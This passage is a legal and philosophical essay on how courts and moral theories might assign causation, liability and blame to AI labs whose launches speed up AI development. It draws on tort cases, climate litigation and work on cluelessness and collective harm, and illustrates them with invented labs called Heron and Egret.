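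The best-known American case on this question is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920). Jacob Anderson sued a railway company after fire destroyed his property. The company's engines had started a fire that may have mingled with others. The trial judge told the jury that the company was liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. The jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83, and the state Supreme Court let the award stand.

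In *Kingston v. Chicago and North Western Railway* (1927), Wisconsin's highest court also made a railway pay for the whole loss after its fire merged with one of unknown origin. But the judges suggested that they would have excused the railway if it had proved that the other fire had a natural cause, such as lightning, or was so large that it engulfed the railway's fire. By analogy, a careless lab would do better to argue that falling chip prices would have led to the same harm than that an equally careless rival would have caused it.

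### Two labs and one hospital

Suppose Heron, the invented lab, and a rival called Egret each carelessly release a model that can break into hospital computers. A gang uses both models to attack the same hospital, and both get in at the same moment. The ventilators stop and a patient suffers brain damage. Either model alone would have caused the injury, so under the but-for test neither lab's release counts as a cause. Lawyers have proposed three ways to fix the test.

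Under the substantial-factor test from *Anderson*, a jury would probably find both labs liable. The test's weakness is that nobody has defined "substantial". If Egret's model had contributed only one stolen password, two juries could easily disagree about whether that was substantial.

The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US law and often guide judges, dropped the phrase from its third Restatement of tort law and replaced it with a rule for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would have caused the harm by itself at the same time, each counts as a cause, so both labs caused the patient's injury. The condition "at the same time" matters a great deal for timelines. If Egret's model would have taken another month to get in, the rule doesn't apply, and it isn't needed, because without Heron the patient would have had another month of health. Heron therefore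 passes the ordinary but-for test for an injury on that date.

The third repair comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s. An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the harm. One such set consists of Heron's model, the gang's use of it and the hospital's poorly protected computers. Without Heron's model, that set would not be sufficient, so Heron is a cause. The same reasoning applies to Egret.

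This test also works if the gang uses only Heron's model and keeps Egret's ready in case the first attack fails. Under the but-for test, Heron is still not a cause, because Egret's model would have done the same damage. But Egret's model belongs to no sufficient set, because nobody ran it, so Heron is a cause and Egret is not. The moral argument that somebody else would have done it therefore has little force at this stage of a lawsuit, because the person who acted is still a cause even if a replacement was standing by.

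However, a lab can cause an event in this sense and still have a shift of zero. The repaired tests identify who is responsible for the patient's injury, but they don't measure how much sooner it happened or divide the damages. Courts often make each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss and let the wrongdoers settle their shares among themselves, under rules much looser than the Shapley value.

### When nobody can prove whose act did it

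Sometimes a claimant can prove that one of several defendants caused the injury but not which one. Between the 1940s and 1971, many American companies sold DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), one of these daughters could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. California's Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. A company with 30% of the market would owe $300,000 of a $1 million loss.

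Market-share liability worked because the companies sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ, and a developer's logs may show which one a criminal used. The closest parallel is an attack with an altered open-weight model that nobody can trace. A court would then need a measure of market share that reflects the danger. Downloads might not, since the most downloaded model may not be the one criminals use most. Claims about timelines have no equivalent of sales to measure. Dividing damages by research spending would mean assuming that spending shows how much each lab shifted timelines, which is the question in dispute.

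The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, faced a similar problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show whose fibres were responsible. The Lords held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk. In 2006 they limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk, but Parliament soon restored full liability for mesothelioma.

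To use this rule against AI developers, a claimant would need an injury that had already happened, a breach of duty by each developer, and proof that they had all added to the same kind of risk. If a court wanted to divide the damages in proportion to the risk each developer had added, it would also need to know those amounts. In asbestos cases, judges can start from how long and how heavily each employer exposed the worker, but nobody has a comparable measure for a product launch that may have intensified a race.

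The third approach is to award damages for a lost chance. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless. The delay in treating his cancer cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two, because even with prompt treatment he would probably not have survived that long. Massachusetts' highest court took the opposite view in 2008. It upheld an award of $328,125, which was 37.5% of the full damages, because a doctor's carelessness had cost a patient a 37.5% chance of survival.

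Earlier AI might deprive people of a chance to avoid a disaster by giving them less time to prepare, but that lost chance would be hard to estimate. Doctors can estimate a patient's odds from the records of many similar patients. A claimant against OpenAI would need the odds of a disaster with and without the launch of ChatGPT, and there are no similar launches to compare.

### Paying for the time lost

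English courts have a rule that seems well suited to timelines: someone who brings a harm forward pays only for the time by which they brought it forward. Suppose a man of 50 has a worn spine that has never hurt. A careless driver hits his car, and the pain forces him to stop working. Doctors expect that his spine would have forced him to stop at 55 without the accident, so the driver pays for five years. If the man earned £20,000 a year and meant to retire at 67, he gets about £100,000 in lost earnings instead of £340,000.

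These five years are a shift in the same sense as a shift in AI timelines. The rule also handles partial replaceability sensibly, because the driver has to pay even though the pain was inevitable, but only for the years of pain that the victim would not have suffered anyway. Under the same rule, a lab that brought a harm forward by 13 months would have to pay for 13 months of it.

The kind of event that would have caused the harm later can matter as much as its timing. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), a man hurt his back at work in 1973, and three years later an unrelated spinal disease left him unable to work at all. The House of Lords made his employer pay only for the time before the disease. But in *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot the same leg, which surgeons then had to amputate. The Lords held that the driver still owed as much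 as before the shooting.

The judges in *Jobling* criticised the reasoning in *Baker*, but the two cases and *Kingston* together suggest that courts are more willing to reduce damages when the other cause is natural than when it is a second wrongdoer. A lab arguing that a rival would have done the same thing six months later might therefore have to show that the rival would have acted lawfully. Neither English case settles this, because the disease and the shooting happened, whereas the rival's act is hypothetical.

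The rule fits AI timelines less well once we ask what the injury is. If a translator loses her work to a chatbot a year earlier than she otherwise would have, her loss is easy to calculate as one year's earnings. But she has no claim, because it is lawful to compete by offering a better or cheaper product. Earlier AI may also benefit her, for example through an earlier cure for a disease.

The most serious harms that people fear fit this approach even less well. Suppose the launch makes AI arrive two weeks earlier, which leaves safety researchers less time and raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 10.1%. The harm is the added risk, so a court that paid for two weeks of acceleration would be valuing the wrong thing. The added risk is a lost chance of avoiding catastrophe, and English courts don't compensate for lost chances in injury cases.

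### If another supplier would fill the gap

Courts have heard the replaceability argument most often from companies that sell fossil fuels. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company that wanted to open a coal mine in New South Wales argued that steelmakers would buy their coal elsewhere if the court rejected the mine. Judge Brian Preston was not persuaded that another mine would replace this one. He added that a mine with unacceptable effects does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine might have the same effects. He refused permission, partly because of the damage to the landscape and the local community.

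The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) gave the argument more weight when it overturned an order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. About two thirds of the emissions Shell reported from customers' use of its products came from oil and gas that other companies produced and Shell resold. Shell could have obeyed the order by reselling less, but in that case other traders would have sold the same fuel. Shell's economic expert pointed out that the energy trader Enron's bankruptcy in 2001 affected the spot market for oil for only a few months.

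Milieudefensie, the environmental group that had sued Shell, cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences, world consumption would fall by 20 to 60% of the lost American production, because others would replace the rest. The judges answered that this research concerned production limits across a huge country, and that other companies can more easily make up for a limit on one company's sales. This was only an additional reason, as they had already rejected the claim because climate science does not set a specific percentage for Shell.

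The two courts differed partly over which side had the burden of proof. Preston expected the mining company to show that another mine would replace its coal, whereas the Dutch judges expected Milieudefensie to show that other traders would not replace Shell. The side that has to prove the counterfactual will probably lose when the evidence is as thin as it is for most AI launches.

The Dutch distinction between production and resale applies quite well to AI. A company that sells access to somebody else's model is easy to replace, but few companies can train such a model. A claim that a launch made rivals hurry would probably fail, even though the reaction of rivals is the largest part of the timeline shift in many estimates for ChatGPT. Milieudefensie had argued that an order against Shell would make other investors more cautious, and the judges called this effect too speculative and too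 far removed from Shell's own conduct.

The judges left open some limits on supply. They accepted that investment in new fields can lock customers into fossil fuels for decades, because companies that have paid for pipelines and terminals want to keep using them. The law firm Stibbe, in its commentary *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*, reads this as a hint that a ban on new fields might be possible. The case was still before the Dutch Supreme Court in October 2026, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), which appeared on a website critical of Shell.

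### Counting the emissions before approving the mine

Fossil-fuel companies and the authorities that approve their projects lost several cases in 2026, mostly over what they have to assess rather than what they have to pay for. In June a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn, according to Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

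In October the High Court of Australia ruled three to two that the approval of a coal mine expansion was invalid. Drugmand (2026), in *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*, reports that burning the exported coal would produce 98% of the project's 870 million tonnes of carbon pollution. The law required the planning commission to consider whether to impose conditions to minimise those emissions, and the commission had not done so.

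Norway's Supreme Court followed on 13 November, invalidating the approvals of three North Sea oil and gas fields because the government had not assessed the emissions from burning their output (Drugmand, 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). The fields can keep operating while the government reassesses them. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green, 2026) finds both advances and setbacks in the ruling, judged by how transparent and accountable it makes such decisions.

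The Norwegian dispute included a strong version of the argument that others would fill the gap. Since autumn 2021, the energy ministry, Energidepartementet (2026), has calculated both gross and net emissions when it considers a new field. The net figure subtracts emissions from fuel that people would have burned anyway. The environmental groups' lawyers, Simonsen Vogt Wiig (2025), disputed a forecast that the projects would reduce global emissions, calling it unsound. The forecast could be true only if the energy that replaced Norwegian oil and gas were dirtier. The equivalent in AI is a lab's claim that it makes the world safer because its replacement would be more reckless.

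According to Tveitdal (2026), in *Jussprofessor*, the ruling also requires the government to consider each field's emissions together with those of other existing and approved Norwegian projects. A similar rule for AI would be easier to apply than a claim for damages, because nobody would need to prove an injury. Before a major launch, a regulator could require a lab to estimate how much the launch would speed up its rivals, as OpenAI once did voluntarily for GPT-4. If the regulator considered the launches together, ten labs could not each settle the matter by reporting an effect close to zero.

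### Why speeding up a field is not a legal wrong

Recent work on AI liability mostly concerns people whom an AI system has already injured. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales warned that there may be nobody to hold liable when a system acts autonomously and its workings are opaque. Andrea Bertolini, in a 2025 study for the European Parliament, recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, so that victims would not have to prove fault. He also wanted them to have a single company to sue, so they would not have to work out which of several developers and suppliers was to blame. But they would still have to show that the system had harmed them.

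European law is about to make causation easier to prove. New product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove what caused the damage, a court can presume the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. The damage must still be of a listed kind, such as injury, damage to property or loss of data, and the list does not include the early arrival of a technology.

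The American law professor Gabriel Weil has come closest to making developers pay for risk itself. In 2024 he proposed that courts treat the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. He would also add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate, but courts could award them only after such an accident.

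A claim against a lab only for bringing AI forward would fail at several points. In negligence, the claimant has to show that the lab owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused them a kind of damage that the law recognises. A lab has no general duty to the public to make slow progress. An increased risk of harm isn't enough either. In 2007 the House of Lords rejected claims by workers with pleural plaques, which are symptomless scars left by asbestos. The scars showed that the men had been exposed, and some feared cancer, but the court held that neither the risk of cancer nor the fear of it counted as damage.

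The claimant would also have to trace the harm through the decisions of investors and rival companies, who chose for themselves how to respond. A court might well find the link too remote, as the Dutch judges did with Shell's influence on other investors.

Legislators could avoid most of these problems by prohibiting specific conduct, as they do with speeding. If they required every lab to wait 60 days before using a new model in its own research, a regulator could fine a lab that waited only 30, without showing that anyone had been harmed or that advanced AI would arrive sooner.

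## How should an uncertain estimate affect blame?

A court can dismiss a claim for lack of evidence, but people blame AI companies even when the evidence is thin. Many people feel they should blame a company less if nobody knows how much difference its decision made. Whether they should depends on what is uncertain: how much the decision sped up AI development, whether it sped it up at all, or whether speeding it up was bad.

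Suppose Heron, the invented lab, launches a product. Forecasters see a 50% chance that the launch does not change when advanced AI arrives, a 40% chance that it brings AI forward by two weeks, and a 10% chance that it sets off a race and brings AI forward by six months. Two weeks is 0.46 months, so the expected shift is

0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.78 months

or about 24 days. More than three quarters of it comes from the unlikely race.

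Uncertainty about the size of the effect does not by itself reduce the expected harm. If each extra day does the same harm, this launch is as bad in expectation as one that is certain to bring AI forward by 24 days. The 24-day average already includes the chance that the launch had no effect, so halving it for that reason would count the same doubt twice.

The 10% chance should count even though it is speculative. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls it a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are very high or when people take the chance many times. He imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million. If each reactor component has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many reactors with many such components, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon.

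### Is earlier AI worse?

Uncertainty about whether acceleration is good or bad reduces the expected harm, because possible benefits offset possible harms. Suppose there is a 60% chance that each month of acceleration does one unit of harm, and a 40% chance that it does one unit of good. The expected harm is then 0.2 units a month. For Heron's launch, with an estimated 0.78 months of acceleration, the expected harm is 0.78 × 0.2, or about 0.16 units. That is a fifth of what it would be if acceleration were certainly bad. If harm and good were equally likely, the expected harm would be zero.

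This calculation assumes that the size of the shift is unrelated to whether it is harmful. But the six-month shift comes from a race, which leaves companies less time for safety. If acceleration through a race is certain to be harmful, the expected harm quadruples to 0.64 units.

A rough calculation shows how easily the verdict on speeding up AI can change from bad to good. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, getting it two weeks sooner would save about 1.2 million people. But researchers would also have two weeks less to make it safe. If that raises the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds eight million expected deaths, and the earlier arrival is clearly bad. If it raises the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it adds 800,000, and the earlier arrival is slightly good. Nobody can estimate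 the effect of two weeks on that risk to within a factor of ten.

If future generations count, the risk of extinction matters far more than the cures. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Earlier AI might lower the risk by helping to stop a pandemic, or by arriving while chips are still scarce enough to keep its later progress gradual. But it would also give governments less time to pass laws and researchers less time to learn how to control AI.

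### Consequences nobody can foresee

Philosophers call this kind of ignorance cluelessness. James Lenman made the problem well known in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), which attacks consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (Shiller, 2020) quotes Lenman's main example. A century before the birth of Jesus, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

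Most acts affect who is born later, if only by changing when people meet, and those people affect others in turn. We can therefore foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out Lenman's objection that consequentialists could then hardly know whether even Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, which is absurd.

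Sixteen years later, in *Cluelessness*, Greaves accepted that we cannot know which of two acts will turn out better, because their unforeseen effects do not simply cancel out. If an act has a million later effects, each equally likely to add one unit of good or one of harm, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average. But the total is as likely to be good as bad, so its expected value is zero. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator, but it is equally plausible that *not* helping her would. Greaves calls such cases simple, and thinks we can ignore the unforeseen effects when deciding what to do.

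This reply relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, which does contradict itself in its general form. Suppose we know only that somebody will take a book from a shelf. The chance that it is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if we list every colour. Greaves answers that a restricted version must still be right, since medical statistics depend on something like it. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that we could not make rational decisions at all without the principle.

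In what Greaves calls complex cases, we have reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be better than those of another, different reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that prevents malaria by giving out bednets. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

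Acceleration is a complex case because the argument that researchers need more time and the argument that sick people need cures rest on different evidence and may not cancel out. A launch also has simple effects, such as changing which engineers meet and have children, but those can be ignored. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases, but it concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes, which would not make acceleration easier to judge.

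Shiller responds that the effects of ordinary acts fade. If chance events are common enough, an ordinary act eventually makes no difference to how history turns out. Even if he is right about sparing a stranger, his argument gives little comfort about AI, because later chance events can't undo an extinction.

### When the odds themselves are vague

The 60% chance that acceleration is harmful is an invented figure, and a thoughtful person might refuse to give any single number. Philosophers often represent such a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities. If the set runs from 40% to 80%, the expected effect of Heron's launch ranges from 0.16 units of good to 0.47 units of harm.

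Mogensen considers a rule for such cases called maximality, which permits an act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set. On these numbers, launching is worse than waiting at 80% but better at 40%, so Heron may do either. Mogensen applies the same reasoning to charities and finds that a person who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer saving lives with bednets to paying for sick children's wishes. He is inclined to believe that the bednets are better, but can't find a decision theory that supports this without understating our uncertainty. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends the similar position that an act can be neither good, bad, nor neutral in expectation.

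Greaves discusses two other rules. One permits an act only if no alternative is better on *any* probability in the set, so Heron would act wrongly whether it launched or waited. The other makes it indeterminate whether launching is permissible. Greaves finds this second rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

None of these rules shows that Heron's launch was harmless. Greaves herself points out that decisions about going to war or raising taxes also have good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. People still blame a government that starts a war carelessly, and a lab that pleads cluelessness would have to excuse that government too.

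### Should doubt reduce blame?

One argument for going easier on a lab is that blame, like a court verdict, requires the right kind of evidence. The clearest example in Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* is a stolen phone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Jake is the better bet, but he could fairly protest that you know nothing about him in particular. If instead a witness who is right 90% of the time said he took it, you could believe that he did, even though the probability of his guilt would be slightly lower.

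The evidence against AI labs also comes in these two kinds. The claim that famous products usually make rivals hurry is like the statistic about men. The Reuters report that rumours about Claude led OpenAI to hurry is more like the witness's testimony, although its sources are anonymous. A critic who has only the general pattern should be slower to accuse a particular lab of speeding up its rivals.

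The lab may also say it could not have known that its product would start a race. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers disagree about whether people deserve blame only when they realise they are acting wrongly, or also when they could have realised it. On either view, a lab that had no way of foreseeing the race has a good excuse.

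Both arguments are much weaker when a lab knowingly takes a risk. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, imagines a psychopath who connects a doomsday device to a coin toss, so that billions die if the coin lands heads. Beforehand, we can say only that they might die, not that they would. Setting up the device is plainly wrong even if the coin lands tails. Unlike the psychopath, most people who launch AI products expect to do good. But if they know a launch has a serious chance of making a catastrophe more likely, the fact that the chance is below 50% does not excuse them.

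Before GPT-4 came out, forecasters told OpenAI that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, so OpenAI cannot say that nobody could have foreseen the risk. A lab that never asks forecasters will know less, but choosing not to find out shouldn't excuse it from blame.

Labs also have to treat credit and blame consistently. Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months because Anthropic held Claude back depends on the same kind of guesswork as the estimate that rumours about Claude hurried ChatGPT's release. Anyone who accepts the first despite the uncertainty can't dismiss the second as too speculative. A lab is also inconsistent if it promises to bring cures sooner but denies that it is speeding up AI.

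### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Amodei's two cases still differ in an important way, because he chose to hold Claude back but did not choose to have rumours spread. If the rumours did hurry ChatGPT, Anthropic contributed to a result it was trying to avoid. We can regret that result, and even ask Anthropic to help repair the damage, without thinking it made a bad decision. Whether the decision was bad depends on how likely a leak seemed in the summer of 2022 and how hard the company tried to prevent one.

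Mogensen retells a story that separates the two questions. As a child, Johann Kühberger is supposed to have saved the young Hitler from drowning in the Danube. The outcome was dreadful, but nobody would blame Kühberger for the rescue. Hájek's psychopath is the reverse case if the coin lands tails, since he deserves blame even though nobody died.

The same launch can therefore have two estimates. Suppose the forecasters' 0.78 months was the best estimate when Heron launched its product. Four years later, emails from two rivals show that they abandoned their safety tests to catch up, and the best estimate rises to five months. The five-month estimate is the right one for a history of AI, or for deciding how much Heron should now do to make up for the harm. But anyone judging whether Heron's managers acted badly should use the 0.78-month estimate, unless the managers could have learned in advance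 how their rivals would react.

Hájek raises a deeper problem for blaming people for outcomes. He argues that if the world involves real chance, there is often no fact about what would have happened otherwise, just as there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. So there may be no true answer to when OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT if it had never heard of Claude. An estimate of a shift can still be valid, because it compares expected dates and does not need a single alternative history. But a critic can then say only that Heron made an earlier arrival more likely, not that AI would definitely have come later without it.

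### Harm that several labs do together

Even a certain estimate can seem to leave nobody to blame. If three labs publish the same dangerous method in the same week, each can prove that the method would have come out that week anyway.

Parfit discusses a case similar to the two merging fires. Two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit concludes that an act that makes nobody worse off by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he limits the set to acts by the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group includes X and Y but not a bystander such as Fred Astaire, even though the victim would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

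For the three labs, the smallest group is all three, so if publishing the method was harmful, each acted wrongly. The test is less clear when any two of the three labs are enough to cause the harm. No single lab could have prevented it by dropping out, but any two could have, so three different pairs each count as the smallest group. Parfit acknowledges that his principle needs an addition for cases like this.

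Another of Parfit's cases supports a defence of labs that join a race late. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, and calls X "the real murderer", because the man was about to die whatever Y did. By the same reasoning, a lab could be right to join a race if it makes the result no worse and does some good that nobody else would do. But the lab has to be as sure as Y that the harm is coming anyway, and joining must not bring the harm any sooner. A company that brings in new money or alarms its rivals doesn't meet the second condition.

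Parfit also gives a reason not to use equal shares when deciding what to do. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth person can either join them or save ten other people alone. If all five go to the platform, an equal division credits each with 20 lives, and so does the Shapley value. A fifth person who chose the larger share would therefore join the platform, which would save no additional miners and leave the ten others to die.

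*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* describes two objections to Parfit's treatment of joint harm. Jackson denies that consequentialists are mistaken to look only at the effects of single acts. Eggleston thinks Parfit's view implies that merely taking part in something can matter morally, which would conflict with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares. The article replies that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set, even if taking part has no moral weight of its own. A lab therefore does not clear itself by proving that it made no difference, but none of this shows how much blame each lab deserves.

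### Three rules for discounting blame

Someone who still wants to adjust blame for uncertainty could use one of three rules:

- **The proof rule:** blame Heron for the expected harm only if its launch probably did harm.
- **The confidence rule:** multiply the expected harm by the chance that the launch did harm.
- **The expected-harm rule:** blame Heron in proportion to the expected harm, with no further discount.

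Heron's launch has a 50% chance of bringing AI forward, and there is a 60% chance that doing so is bad. If these are independent, the launch has a 30% chance of doing harm. The table compares Heron's launch with one that has the same expected harm but no uncertainty.

| Rule | Blame for Heron's launch | Blame for a launch certain to do 0.16 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 0 | 0.16 |
| Confidence | 0.05 | 0.16 |
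| Expected harm | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The proof rule fails when many labs take similar risks. If ten labs each make a launch like Heron's and the effects add up, their total expected harm is 1.6 units, yet none of them is to blame under the rule. The rule also treats a 49% chance of a disaster as better than a 51% chance of a trivial harm.

The confidence rule counts the same doubt twice. A hundred launches like Heron's would do about as much harm on average as a hundred whose effects are certain, but would attract less than a third of the blame. The rule also gives labs a reason to keep their plans and internal forecasts secret, because critics who know less will be less confident.

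The expected-harm rule avoids both problems, but it lets possible benefits fully cancel possible harms. A launch that is equally likely to kill a million people or save a million gets the same score as one that affects nobody. The people it might kill never agreed to the gamble, and most of us would think they had a complaint. The rule also scores each of the three labs that published together at zero, so we have to apply it to the group as well as to each lab.

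The rule also depends on whose probabilities it uses. Using Heron's own would reward wishful thinking, because founders who had persuaded themselves that early AI was probably good would deserve no blame. Using today's would mean blaming Heron for things nobody knew at the time. It would be fairer to use the odds a careful outsider would have given just before the launch, but hardly any lab has asked an outsider for such odds.
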